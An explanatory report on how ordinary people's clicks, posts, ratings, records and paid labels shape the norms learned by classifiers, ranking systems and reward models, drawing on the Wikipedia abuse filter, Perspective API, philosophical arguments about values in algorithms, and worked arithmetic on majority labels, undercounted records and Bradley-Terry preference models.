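# How data from ordinary people shapes the norms in machine-learning and sorting algorithms

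## What it means for an algorithm to learn norms from people's data

Much of the software that sorts people and content learns its behaviour from examples, whereas older software followed rules written by a programmer. Most of the examples come from people who had no part in designing the system, but who clicked on a link, posted a comment, rated a restaurant, went to hospital, or answered labelling questions for pay. Their ideas of proper conduct shape the system through this data, as do their preferences and the unequal treatment some of them have received. Researchers disagree about how much of a system's behaviour comes from these people and how much from those who collected the data and decided how to use it.

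In this report, a "sorting algorithm" is a system that puts people or content into classes or into an order of priority. In programming, the same term means a routine that puts a list into alphabetical or numerical order. A classifier assigns each case to a category, such as "breaks the rules" or "does not". A ranking system orders people or content, as in search results, a social-media feed or a list of workers shown to a client.

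### Learning from labelled examples

Most classifiers are built with a procedure called supervised learning. For example, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon's *Ex Machina* (2016) used it to build a filter for abusive comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages, where editors argue and sometimes insult each other.

The researchers first drew 37,611 comments at random from the 63 million discussion comments posted on English Wikipedia from 2004 to 2015. Fewer than 1% were attacks, too few examples to learn much from, so the researchers added 78,126 comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, taken from around the time of each block. About 17% of those were attacks.

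Paid workers on a crowdsourcing site then supplied the labels, which are the answers the system learns to reproduce. At least ten workers read each comment and said whether it contained a personal attack or harassment. They often disagreed. Their agreement was 0.45 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

The third ingredient is a measure of error. The program uses the words or short runs of characters in each comment to compute a probability that the comment is an attack, and a formula compares that probability with the label. Suppose seven workers in ten saw an attack. If the label records the split, as 0.7, then a prediction of 0.7 gives an error of 0.61 on the measure that Wulczyn and colleagues used, and a prediction of 0.99 gives 1.39. If the label records only the majority's verdict, as 1, the same two predictions give errors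 of 0.36 and 0.01, so the error is lower when the program is nearly certain, even though three of the ten workers disagreed. Training repeatedly adjusts the program's internal numbers until the total error across the examples is as low as it will go. The researchers tried both kinds of label, and training on the split labels worked better, even for predicting the majority's verdict.

Training produces a fitted rule that anyone can apply to new cases. The researchers tested theirs on labelled comments they had held back, then ran it on all 63 million. They estimated that it did as well as the pooled judgment of three crowd workers, measured against the judgments of other crowd workers. Nobody had an independent record of which comments "really" were attacks, and it is hard to imagine what such a record would be.

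The project fed into the much larger Perspective API, a free abuse-scoring service launched in 2017 by Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary where two of the three researchers worked. At its peak the service handled 500 million requests a day, according to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), and publishers such as the *New York Times* built it into their comment systems. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's last day.

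### Norms, values and inequalities

Whether the Wikipedia filter learned a norm against insults depends on what a norm is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) sets out the most widely used definition, which comes from the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri. A social norm is a rule that people prefer to follow on condition that they believe enough other people in the group follow it in situations of this kind (an empirical expectation), and that enough other people expect them to follow it and may punish them if they don't (a normative expectation). How many is "enough" varies from person to person. An editor who holds back an insult because she thinks other editors do the same, and would think badly of her otherwise, is following a norm. She may well trade insults herself on a forum where everyone else does.

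The definition distinguishes norms from common habits that people would keep whatever their neighbours did, such as brushing their teeth in the morning. The definition also allows for norms that leave no direct trace in behaviour. The encyclopedia cites an anthropologist's report that the Ik, a hunter-gatherer people, hunted alone in a time of hunger so that nobody could oblige them to share the catch. The norm of sharing explained what they did, but a program trained on records of who shared food with whom would have had very few examples of sharing to learn from.

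A norm is also different from the sum of private opinions. In a 1972 study, every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would be. The labels these landlords gave would therefore depend on whether they were asked for their own view or for what landlords in general accept.

The labellers in the Wikipedia project gave their own verdicts on the comments and were not asked what Wikipedia's editors expect of each other. So on Bicchieri's account, the filter reproduces judgments that a norm probably helped to shape, but it does not learn the norm itself. On a rival account by Geoffrey Brennan and colleagues, a norm exists when a significant share of a group holds attitudes in favour of a principle and a significant share knows this. The labels come somewhat closer to capturing a norm in this sense, because they can be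 evidence of the attitudes, though not of the knowledge.

Data can also carry people's values, meaning what they prioritize when they cannot have everything. People in a comment section may rank civility above frankness, or the reverse. In *Desired behaviors*, Schwerzmann and Campolo (2025) describe norms as the form in which values come to guide action.

Unlike a norm, an inequality is a fact about how people have been treated, and it can enter a system without anyone approving of it. Early versions of the comment filter Perspective API scored harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* explains that the labellers had not made a mistake. Most of the training comments that contained terms for race, religion or gender really were abusive, because people use those terms to abuse others online, and the filter came to treat the words themselves as a sign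 of abuse. This could happen even if no labeller believed that gay men should keep quiet about being gay. More careful labelling would not have fixed the problem, because the training set lacked enough ordinary, friendly comments in which people mentioned who they were.

### Four ways of supplying data, and who knows about it

*The Dimensions of Data Labor* (Li, Vincent and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes whether people know that a system is capturing what they do from whether they know what the data are for. Both vary a good deal with how people supply the data.

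**Behaviour** includes the links people make, what they click on, what they buy and how long they watch. *Influencing recommendation algorithms to reduce the spread of unreliable news* describes how a news aggregator such as Reddit moves articles up or down according to what readers open, comment on and vote for. Li and colleagues class logs of this kind as data that people mostly do not know they are producing. They also include reCAPTCHA, the picture puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. People who solve it are labelling images, though those who understand the puzzle's background do so knowingly.

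People usually create **writing and images** for purposes other than training algorithms. ImageNet, the collection on which researchers built much of modern image recognition, contains millions of pictures taken by hundreds of thousands of people, as *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020) points out. Conversations with chatbots are a newer source. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined the privacy policies of six large American developers as of May 2025 and found that all six appeared to train on users' chats by default. The terms were spread across many documents, at least six in OpenAI's case.

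In a June 2026 survey of 1,944 American adults, reported in DuckDuckGo's *56% of AI enthusiasts (and a third of all users) tell chatbots*, 53% did not know, or were not sure, that most chatbots train on conversations by default. Publicity can inform people without winning their approval. When Meta announced that it would train on Europeans' personal data, about three quarters of 1,000 German users had heard of the plan but only 7% wanted it, according to noyb's *only 7% of users want Meta to use their personal data* (2025). DuckDuckGo sells privacy products and noyb campaigns for privacy, so the figures on what people want deserve more caution than those on what they had heard. Some people learn about the training only after it has happened, like the user quoted in *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) who wrote "I only just found out" about two years of posts that had already been used.

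**Deliberate judgments** are ratings, reports of bad posts, the thumbs up or down under a chatbot's answer, and paid labels. People who give them know that they are passing judgment and that someone is collecting it, but they often know much less about how it will be used. A person who reports a post wants it gone and may never think of the report as a training example. Paid labellers are not always better informed. *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022) found that clients often withheld information from labellers about the clients' plans and the models being trained. Workers told the researchers that knowing more would help them do the job better.

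**Records** are the data that institutions keep about people, such as medical files, arrests and grades. The label often has to be inferred from something else in the file. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* gives two examples: a raised level of the protein troponin in the blood can stand for a heart attack, and the cost of a patient's care can stand for how much care the patient needs. Cost is a proxy label, a recorded quantity used in place of the thing of interest. Unlike the troponin level, it depends on what the health system chose to spend as well as on how ill the patient was. The people in such records have not judged or posted anything, and a visit to the doctor gives them little reason to suspect that they are supplying training data. The file mostly records how the institution treated them.

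### Reward models

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, add a further step. A model first trains on a vast amount of text by predicting the next word or piece of a word. Schwerzmann and Campolo call the patterns it picks up an "is" normativity, which they contrast with the "ought" that developers introduce afterwards. To do this, developers commonly show people two answers to the same request and ask which is better. They then train a second model, the reward model, to score answers so that the ones people preferred tend to score higher. A formula converts the gap between two scores into the probability that a person would choose one answer over the other. This is supervised learning again, with a choice between two answers as the label. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards answers that score well.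 Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. With a reward model, a small group's choices can shape a very large number of answers that nobody in the group reads. When OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3 this way, it used about 40 contractors, whom its researchers called "clearly not representative" of the people the model would affect.

### The other parties with influence

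That quotation is from *Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth* (Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff, 2026). Engineers call the set of labels they treat as correct "ground truth". Florian Jaton, who spent 30 months among AI teams, argues in *Ground Truths Are Human Constructions* (Issues in Science and Technology) that such sets reflect the teams that make them. At least four kinds of decision are outside the control of the people whose data is used, though a single company may make all of them.

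People choose the data an algorithm learns from. Wulczyn and colleagues chose to take most of their comments from users whom Wikipedia had blocked, so the administrators who block users also influenced which comments the filter was trained on.

Labellers follow instructions that someone else writes. The same researchers tried several wordings of their question and kept the one on which labellers agreed most. They also wrote test questions, decided which answers were right, and dropped any worker who got fewer than 70% of them. This removed only about 2% of workers, so the effect was probably small, but it gave the researchers the power to exclude people. Perspective API's labelling instructions differed from its public definition of toxicity. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also "likely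 to make someone leave a discussion". According to Hartmann and colleagues, a comment had to meet only one of these two conditions under the labelling scheme.

Setting the objective means deciding what the system should predict or maximise, which categories it should use, and which errors count. Högberg and colleagues give a socially uncontroversial example. A model that sorted the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain was right 74% of the time. When its makers merged the types into five, a new model was right 92% of the time. Neither set of categories is the true one, and which is better depends on whether the user wants to land a rover.

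The last decision is whether to deploy the system, on whom, and what should follow from a score. Perspective API returned a score between 0 and 1, and each website or research team picked its own cut-off, but Jigsaw kept control of the model. After one unannounced retraining, about 10,000 texts in a standard test collection changed from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 changed the other way.

### What each kind of evidence can answer

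No single method can determine how much influence each of these parties has. Philosophical argument can address whether anyone could assemble data and labels without making value judgments. Mathematical analysis of training starts from the labels as given and can show whose judgments a method favours when people disagree.

Experiments can establish causes. Some vary who labels the data, or what question the labellers are asked, and measure the difference in the labels or the trained system. Others follow people and a system over repeated rounds to see whether the system's outputs change the behaviour it is trained on next. Comparing a model's answers with opinion surveys can show whom the model resembles but not, without other evidence, at which stage of training the resemblance arose.

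Evidence from systems in use is messier but more relevant. Case studies of classifiers trace harm done to particular people back to a particular label or record, and field studies of ranking systems measure the effects that clicks, links and ratings have on working platforms. Information about who wrote the instructions for labellers and who could overrule a labeller comes from interviews, leaked documents and companies' own reports. Trials that give the public a say in these decisions test whether doing so changes the finished system.

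## Philosophical arguments about values in data and labels

Nobody in this debate denies that values reach learning programs through data. The disagreement is over whether an engineer who took the data as given could build the program without making any ethical or political judgment, and whether the people the data comes from have a say in the result or only affect it.

### Whether a program could be free of values

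In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson asks whether an imaginary engineer with superhuman abilities and no interests of her own would still have to rely on values. If she would, the need for values comes from the task rather than from the people who do it.

Johnson argues against the value-free ideal, a view from the philosophy of science. According to this ideal, social and ethical values may guide which problems people study and what they do with the answers, but only "epistemic" values, those that help us reach the truth, should guide how they draw conclusions from evidence. The usual list of epistemic values is Thomas Kuhn's: accuracy, consistency, simplicity, breadth of scope and fruitfulness. Applied to software, the ideal allows social and ethical values in the data and in the final decision, but not in the design of the program that connects the two.

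Her first argument goes roughly like this:

1. Any set of examples fits more than one rule for cases outside the set.
2. A program that generalizes must therefore rely on assumptions that the examples do not supply.
3. Choosing these assumptions, or justifying the choice, sooner or later involves social or ethical values.
4. So the design of the program depends on such values.

The first two premises are hard to deny. Two abuse filters could agree on every labelled comment and disagree about the next one posted. The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which Johnson supports partly by noting that epistemic values conflict. A simple model and a flexible one each have advantages, and an engineer defending her choice between them will probably end up appealing to what the program is for.

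Johnson also argues that a value that looks purely epistemic, such as simplicity, can take on the politics of its setting. American regulators approved the sleeping pill Ambien in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women, after trials that ignored average sex differences in metabolism. Twenty years later, researchers found that women had been getting nearly twice the dose they should, and many were unfit to drive the next morning. Johnson says it was simpler to assume one kind of body, and the one assumed was male. A defender of the ideal could answer that the assumption was false, and that more concern for accuracy would have exposed it without an appeal to fairness. But researchers can't check every possible difference between patients, and their choice of which ones to check may well depend on whose safety they have in mind.

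Sterkenburg (2024), in *Values in machine learning*, held that a general argument from gaps in the evidence does not establish Johnson's conclusion. By December 2025, in a revised *Values in Machine Learning*, Sterkenburg had accepted that value judgments are inevitable in design but still found some of the arguments "too quick". The paper distinguishes values that cause a choice from values that give a reason for it. Values are always present as causes, since somebody had to want the program built, so the claim that they are inevitable in this sense is true but uninteresting. Reasons can be judged separately from motives. A politician who owns nursing homes may vote for more spending on the elderly in order to make money, and the needs of the elderly may still justify the vote. Similarly, an engineer's method may have a sound technical justification whatever her motives were. A gap in the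 evidence shows that she needs some further reason, but it does not show that the reason must be ethical. On Sterkenburg's account, ethics becomes relevant when engineers put the technical reasons into practice.

### When mistakes have unequal costs

Johnson's other main argument is about error, and I think of the two it is the harder to resist.

Any program can be wrong about a new case. How sure people should be before acting on its output depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is an ethical question. The philosopher Richard Rudner first made this argument in 1953, about scientists. Johnson compares two uses of a program that detects human shapes. People can put up with 75% accuracy if it switches on the lights in an office, but it has to be nearly perfect if it stops a self-driving car from hitting pedestrians.

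Deciding whether to hide a comment that may be an attack requires a value judgment about how bad each possible mistake would be. Suppose that the comment is an attack with probability p, that hiding a harmless comment does harm a, and that leaving up an attack does harm b. The expected harm is (1 − p) × a from hiding the comment and p × b from leaving it up, so hiding it is better when p is above a / (a + b). This cut-off is 0.5 if the two mistakes are equally bad, and 0.75 if hiding a harmless comment is three times as bad as leaving up an attack. Labels that record only whether a comment is an attack cannot determine the ratio of a to b, however many there are.

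The best defence of the value-free ideal concedes that accepting or rejecting a hypothesis involves value judgements. In 1956 Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner that scientists need do neither, since they can state a probability and leave the decision to others. The makers of COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend, describe its role in much the same way. Their guide lists five steps in managing a case, and the score belongs to the first. Perspective API similarly left each website to choose its own cut-off.

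Rudner anticipated this argument and replied that stating that the probability is 0.7 means accepting the claim that it is 0.7, which may also be wrong. Jeffrey's supporters answer that having a degree of confidence is not an act, so there is no risk to weigh. Dressel, in *Inductive risk*, likewise argues that the possibility of error does not force an ideal scientist, who reasons flawlessly about probabilities, to make such value judgments. Johnson grants that a computer may come closer to this ideal than a person does.

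She also replies that judges do give weight to the scores, whatever the guide recommends. That is a good reason to hold the makers responsible for foreseeable uses, but it doesn't show that the number itself contains an ethical judgment. A stronger reply is that most programs in use go on from a probability to classify the case, and the classification often decides the outcome. Somebody also has to decide how much each kind of error counts in training. The ideal may still hold for the few deployed programs that only update probabilities.

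Search companies often say that they rank by relevance alone. Phillips-Brown (2023), in *Algorithmic neutrality*, argues that this is impossible. Suppose a search engine has to rank two web pages about hurricanes. One is detailed and covers how hurricanes form, an unremarkable storm called Hortense, and forest fires. The other is brief and covers Hurricane Katrina and tornadoes. The detailed page is more informative, but the brief one covers a better-known storm and a kind of disaster more similar to hurricanes. The idea of relevance doesn't determine how much each of these dimensions should count, so whoever builds the search engine must weigh them on other grounds.

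Phillips-Brown answers the objection that the searcher's purpose fixes the weights by arguing that only some purposes are precise enough to do so. When a priest asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, Sutton said that was where the money was. That answer would have suited a fellow robber, but the priest wanted to know about Sutton's character. A child who is simply curious about hurricanes has no purpose precise enough to settle the matter. If the engine instead put first whatever gets the most clicks, popularity would determine the weights, and someone would still have chosen to use popularity.

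Even if nobody can rank by relevance alone, some rankings are better than others. The European Union fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service over competitors, and the impossibility of ranking by relevance alone would have been a poor defence. Phillips-Brown concludes that neutrality is a distraction, and that people should argue about which values play which role.

### Whether a label can be wrong

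In *Assessing biases, relaxing moralism*, Jaton (2021) argues that a "bias-free ML algorithm is an oxymoron," using "bias" in an older, technical sense. In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell pointed out that a program with no bias towards some generalizations over others could do no better than look up the examples it had already seen. Jaton extends the term to sets of labels, which define what a program should learn and let researchers measure how well it has learned it. Without such a reference point, nothing would count as a right answer.

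Programs that learn from unlabelled data are still tested against labels made by people. Jaton looked at four award-winning papers on image programs of this kind, and all four used pictures labelled by people to show that the programs worked. People construct these reference sets by defining the problem, collecting and cleaning the data, and organizing the labelling. Different choices at any of these stages would have led to a different program.

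The argument shows that learning requires some standard, but it doesn't justify any particular one. An abuse filter has to learn from examples of abuse, but not from a collection in which gay people appear mainly as targets. Jaton doesn't claim otherwise, and says that harmful biases must be fought.

During training, the labels define what is correct, so when the program's output differs from a label, the difference counts as the program's error. Critics can still object to a label on several grounds, the simplest being that a worker misread the comment or pressed the wrong key.

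Fazelpour and Danks (2021), in *Algorithmic bias*, use the running example of a university that wants to predict which students will succeed. If the record of "success" includes informal assessments by staff, two students who did equally well may get different labels, and the program will learn to predict the staff's prejudices. These labels lack construct validity because they are a distorted measure of student success. Even if they were copied without error, they are wrong when compared with the students' actual work.

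"Personal attack" is a harder case, because what counts as an attack depends at least partly on what people find insulting. A critic can still ask whether the labels match what members of the community expect of each other. Labellers are not always asked about those expectations, and people label differently when asked about a rule than when asked about a fact. A critic can also accept that the labels capture a norm accurately but object to the norm itself. For example, a forum might really expect women to put up with insults. A constructed ground truth is therefore open to criticism, provided that the critic says which standard it fails.

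Jaton follows the philosopher William James in treating morality as the hesitation people feel when they notice that a choice could go more than one way, and prefers this starting point to universal standards. Jaton suggests scoring projects by how many such moments their makers explored and wrote down. This would reward openness, which is rare. But a team could document many doubts and still tell its labellers to apply an unjust rule, so the score is better evidence of care than of correct labels.

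### Which part of the system is biased

Fazelpour and Danks define bias as systematic deviation from a standard, which may be statistical, moral or social. Suppose racism at a university holds some students back. A program that predicts lower marks for them may be statistically unbiased because its predictions match the records, but it may be morally biased if the university uses it to reject such students. Correcting the moral bias may then require deliberately introducing a statistical bias.

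The definition helps with a long-running debate over whether algorithms themselves can be biased or only their data can. In 2020, a program for sharpening blurred pictures turned a picture of Barack Obama into one of a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, blamed the training pictures, which mostly showed white people. Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, accepts that data can be at fault but argues that the rules for processing the data can also be at fault.

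One of Stinson's examples is alphabetical sorting, which involves no machine learning. In 2020, Toronto-area school boards assigned children to online classes in alphabetical order and then could not hire teachers fast enough. Children whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited an extra two weeks for lessons, even though the list of names contained no mistakes.

Another example is k-means, a standard method for dividing data points into k groups. It places the centres of the groups to minimize the total distance from the points to their nearest centre. If the data consist of a large, spread-out population and a small one some distance away, and k is 2, both centres can end up inside the large population. The algorithm then treats the small population as outliers. A modified objective gives each population its own centre. Stinson makes the same criticism of maximizing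 average accuracy, which favours whatever works for the majority.

Stinson partly agrees with the objection that alphabetical order is innocent and only the school boards' use of it was unfair, and avoids the problem by defining an algorithm as a set of rules for a particular task. To that extent the dispute is about words. But no correction to the data, other than changing the children's names, would have helped the children in Toronto. Stinson also distinguishes where a bias is located from who is to blame for it. The school boards' procedure could be biased against Chinese-Canadian children without anyone there wishing them harm.

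### From what people did to what people should get

David Hume observed that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. Applied to learning systems, the point can be set out as follows:

1. A model trained on past behaviour or past results predicts what people are likely to do or get.
2. Such a prediction does not imply that anyone should do or get it.
3. An organization that hands out jobs, places or attention according to the prediction therefore needs a further premise, such as "those who resemble past successes deserve the place".
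4. The data cannot supply that premise, so the organization supplies it, and past practice becomes a standard.

When the pandemic led to the cancellation of British school-leaving exams in 2020, officials used a model to adjust the grades that teachers had given. The model relied heavily on each school's past results. According to Stinson, if a school had never produced an A*, the top grade, the model could not predict one for any of its students. Some students with an A* in their mock exams dropped to a C and lost university places. A grade is supposed to show what an individual student has achieved, and earlier students' results are not part of that, even if they were perhaps a reasonable basis for forecasting the school's overall results.

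The philosopher of science Ratti similarly argues that assuming the future will resemble the past is harmless in the natural sciences but can erode human agency when applied to people. Johnson describes a dilemma in which a program that follows unjust patterns will reproduce them, but one that abandons them will predict the present world less accurately, and choosing between the two is a value judgment.

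The best objection to these arguments is that the norm belongs to whoever acts on the prediction, not to the model. Fazelpour and Danks themselves note that the same code can harm a group of students if a university uses it to decide admissions, and help them if the university uses it to decide who gets extra support. On this view, the university is to blame for any harm.

The objection is logically correct, but it is less convincing as a description of how organizations work, because the people who design a model usually have a use in mind and choose what it predicts accordingly. A university that defines success as first-year marks, for example, may disadvantage minority students who face extra difficulties that year, whereas second-year marks might not. An administrator who sees only a score for "student success" may not know that anyone made this choice. A social-media feed orders posts,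 and so distributes attention, without anyone reading the predictions and deciding what to do about them. The norm still belongs to people, both those who set the objective and those who use the result.

### Influence without authority

The people in the data have so far had no part in choosing the standard, even though their behaviour determines much of its content. Causal influence on a system is different from authority over it. A person has causal influence if different data from them would have made the system different, and authority if others recognize their right to decide, or to share in deciding, what the system does.

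Authority and influence do not always go together. A voter in a national election has authority but almost no chance of changing the result. The blocked users whose comments helped to train the Wikipedia filter had no authority, though collectively they had a good deal of influence. They may not have wanted the effect they had, since their insults became examples of what to remove.

Technology companies sometimes describe clicks as votes, which blurs the distinction between the two. Voters know that an election is taking place, can choose how to vote or whether to vote at all, and can challenge the count. A person who lingers over a video may not know how the company will use that information, and has no procedure for objecting to the company's interpretation of it. Voters are often ill-informed, and shops also respond to what people buy without giving customers any authority, but shops do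 not usually claim a public mandate for what they stock.

Farrell and Fourcade (2023), in *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, argue that such claims hide a hierarchy. Likes, clicks and comments produce what they call a "pseudodemocratic" voice of the people, while the company sets the objective that the algorithm maximizes. They also argue that people used to have more ways of answering back. People whom officials put into a category could accept it, dispute it or organize against it, and officials sometimes revised it. But people had to know about the category to respond to it. Under redlining, American lenders refused loans to whole neighbourhoods, many of them poor and Black, and anyone who looked at a map could see it. Individual credit scores were harder to contest as a group, and newer models that use signals such as the average battery level of an applicant's phone are harder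 still. The system still responds to people, but by recording their reactions and reclassifying them without their knowledge.

This broad historical essay does not measure how often people fought their classification in the past or how often they do now. The British students did fight theirs, protesting for days and getting the decision reversed. Their case still fits the argument fairly well, because each student could compare the grade they received with the one their teacher had given, while most users of a ranked feed have nothing to compare it with.

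In *Machine learning and power relations*, Maas (2022) explains why a lack of authority might be wrong even when nobody suffers from it. Maas draws on the republican tradition in political philosophy, especially Philip Pettit's view that people are dominated when they are subject to a power that is both superior and unaccountable. A kind dictator still dominates, because the citizens' safety depends on the dictator's continuing goodwill. Maas applies this view to a bank that uses a machine-learning program to decide on loans. The bank and the program's developers have superior power over applicants, who depend on them for something they need. Because the program is opaque and changes as it learns, it is often unclear who should answer for a refusal and on what grounds. The power is then also unaccountable, which creates at least a potential for domination.

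Domination comes in degrees on this account. It is worse if there is only one bank, or if the applicant needs a home rather than spare cash, and less bad if the bank names someone who must answer for every decision. This last condition points to a weakness in the argument. A court could hold the bank liable for a refusal whether or not anyone can explain how the program reached it, so an opaque program does not by itself make the bank unaccountable. The bank's accountability depends on whether there are rules for holding it liable and whether applicants can use them.

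Maas is concerned with the people a system judges, who are not always the people who supplied its data. In the loan example, if most earlier applicants from a postcode were refused, the program may learn to refuse new ones from the same postcode. The earlier applicants have then affected their neighbours' chances of a loan without knowing it, and neither group had any say in whether postcodes should count.

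Maas considers it unrealistic to give everyone equal power over such systems, and recommends outside audits and a role for affected people during design. Developers who consult these people would also have to say whom they chose and why, how they would weigh conflicting values, and how far an objection could change their decision. Paid labellers resemble voters more than people whose clicks are logged do, but they too generally lack control over the rules they apply. By Maas's test, being able to report that an instruction is unfair gives a labeller some authority only if someone is obliged to respond.

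## How the mathematics of training decides whose judgments prevail

Training turns many people's judgments into one rule. When people disagree, the rule cannot follow all of them, and whose judgments it follows depends on choices of method that can look purely technical. A small example with invented numbers shows how.

### A narrow majority

Suppose that 53% of labellers call a certain type of comment abusive, and that the classifier cannot tell comments of this type apart. It will disagree with 47% of the labels if it calls all of these comments abusive, and with 53% if it calls none of them abusive. Calling a random 53% of them abusive, to reflect the split in opinion, would mean disagreeing with 49.8% of the labels. The classifier that makes the fewest errors therefore always gives the majority's label. The textbook chapter *Classification* gives the general rule that a program minimizes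 errors by predicting an outcome whenever its probability, given everything the program can observe, is above one half. Experiments with real labellers have also found that training can enlarge a small tilt in the labels.

A program trained on vote shares, like the better version of the Wikipedia filter, would instead predict 0.53, so its output still reflects the disagreement. Applying a cut-off removes it again. A website that hides comments scoring above 0.5 will hide every comment of this type, while one that hides those above 0.6 will hide none.

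Something similar happens with real labels. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) compared models' predictions with the actual spread of labellers' answers, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match. Training on vote shares left a gap of 0.36, compared with 0.57 for majority votes. But better predictions of the spread need not change the verdicts. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) used a collection of about 20,000 online posts, each of which three crowd workers had labelled as hateful, offensive or normal. The workers disagreed about 48.7% of the posts in the training set. On disputed posts, a model trained on majority votes gave the minority's label 29% of the time, compared with 31% for a model trained on vote shares. The main benefit of using shares was lower confidence in wrong answers about posts on the border between hateful and offensive (65% on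 average, down from 71%). The researchers also built a model with a separate output for each of 106 labellers, but its verdicts averaged those outputs, and the minority did no better.

The 53% example assumes that the two kinds of error are equally bad. If hiding a harmless comment is so much worse than leaving up a harmful one that the cut-off rises above 0.53, the 47% prevail. The example also assumes that the program can't tell the comments apart. If some are friendly teasing and others are threats, a program that can distinguish them will follow the majority for each kind. Finally, it assumes plenty of labels. With only 100, the side with 53% support would, by chance, have a minority of the labels about a quarter of the time.

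### People who supply more of the data

A norm can have the support of most of the labels without the support of most of the people. Suppose a site has 1,000 users, and 100 of them supply 60% of the training examples. A norm against advertising one's own work is supported by 80% of these heavy users and 30% of everyone else. That makes 80 + 270 = 350 supporters, or 35% of the users, but their share of the labels is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60, or 60%. A classifier that minimizes errors will enforce the norm on every post, although 65% of the users don't hold it.

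With these levels of support, the norm prevails whenever the heavy users supply more than 40% of the examples. This can happen without anyone intending it, though a group that understands the arithmetic can coordinate to raise its share of the examples.

Each heavy user in the example counts for 13.5 times as much as an ordinary user. An engineer can remove the difference by dividing the weight of each label by the number of labels its author supplied. The norm's share then falls to 35%, and it loses. This works only if the data show who supplied each label, which anonymous data may not. It is also not obvious that everyone should count equally. The heavy users might be volunteer moderators who know the site best, or they might just have more free time. Reweighting also cannot give influence to people who supplied no labels.

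The calculation also assumes that everyone judges the same mix of posts. If the heavy users mostly judge posts in one forum, and the program's input includes each post's forum, it will learn to enforce the norm only there. That may suit both groups better than a single rule.

### Records that miss some of the cases

Collecting labels from a wider range of people can correct a lopsided sample. It doesn't help when the label measures the wrong thing.

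Suppose two districts, North and South, have 10,000 residents each, and 10% of the residents in each district commit one offence a year. The police record half of the offences in North and a quarter of those in South. The records then show 500 offenders in North and 250 in South, so a system trained on them will estimate offence rates of 5% and 2.5%. It will score people in North as twice as risky as people in South, although they offend at the same rate, because the police record twice as many of the offences in North.

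With ten times as many residents and the same recording habits, the police would record 5,000 and 2,500 offenders, and the rates would still be 5% and 2.5%. The estimates would be more precise, making the false difference look better established. The mistake can't be detected from the records alone, because police who recorded every offence in two districts with true rates of 5% and 2.5% would produce the same figures. Correcting the rates requires outside information about what the police miss, perhaps from a survey of residents about crimes they have suffered. Dividing each recorded rate by the share of offenders recorded (5% by 0.5 and 2.5% by 0.25) gives the true rate of 10% for both districts.

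Undercounting distorts a comparison between groups only when some groups are undercounted more than others. If the police recorded half of the offences in both districts, the data would show 5% in each. Those figures would understate the amount of crime but still show correctly that the districts were equal, which is all a ranking requires.

Deleting the district from the data may not help either. *Classification* explains that many details, each only weakly related to a person's group, can together identify the group quite accurately, and that a program will use them as a substitute if the group is useful for its predictions. The example also leaves out any effect of the scores on policing. If the police respond to North's higher scores by patrolling there more, they may record a still larger share of its offences.

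### Choices between two answers

To turn the scores of two answers into a probability, reward models usually rely on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. With r standing for an answer's score, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

A gap of 0 between the scores gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices in the data as probable as possible.

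This amounts to treating all the choices as those of one slightly erratic person. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when the choices come from people who want different things, or depend on anything else the reward model cannot see, the scores put the answers in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is its average win rate against the other answers.

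Suppose labellers rank three answers, X, Y and Z. 55% rank X first, Y second and Z third, and 45% rank Y first, Z second and X third. X wins 55% of comparisons with Y and 55% with Z, so its average win rate is 55%. Y wins 45% against X, but everyone prefers it to Z, so its average is 72.5%. Z's average is 22.5%. The reward model therefore scores Y highest, although most labellers prefer X to Y.

Fitting the formula to these choices gives scores of about 1.52 for Y, 0.99 for X and 0 for Z. The probabilities that follow from the scores are some way from the real shares:

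| Comparison | People who prefer the first answer | Prediction from the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| X against Y | 55% | 37% |
| X against Z | 55% | 73% |
| Y against Z | 100% | 82% |

No set of three scores could reproduce all three real shares, but the best fit matches the total of each answer's win rates. X's real win rates add up to 110%, and so do its predicted ones (37% + 73%). *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) uses this property in a short proof of the Borda result. Raising an answer's score raises all of its predicted win rates, so an answer with a higher real total must get a higher score.

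Whether Y deserves to win depends on how much people care, which their choices don't reveal. Suppose the 45% value Y at 1 and X at 0, and the 55% value X at 1. If the 55% value Y at 0.9, Y is worth 0.945 on average and X only 0.55, so Y is an excellent compromise. If they value Y at 0.1, its average drops to 0.505 and X is better, even though everyone ranks the options the same way in both cases.

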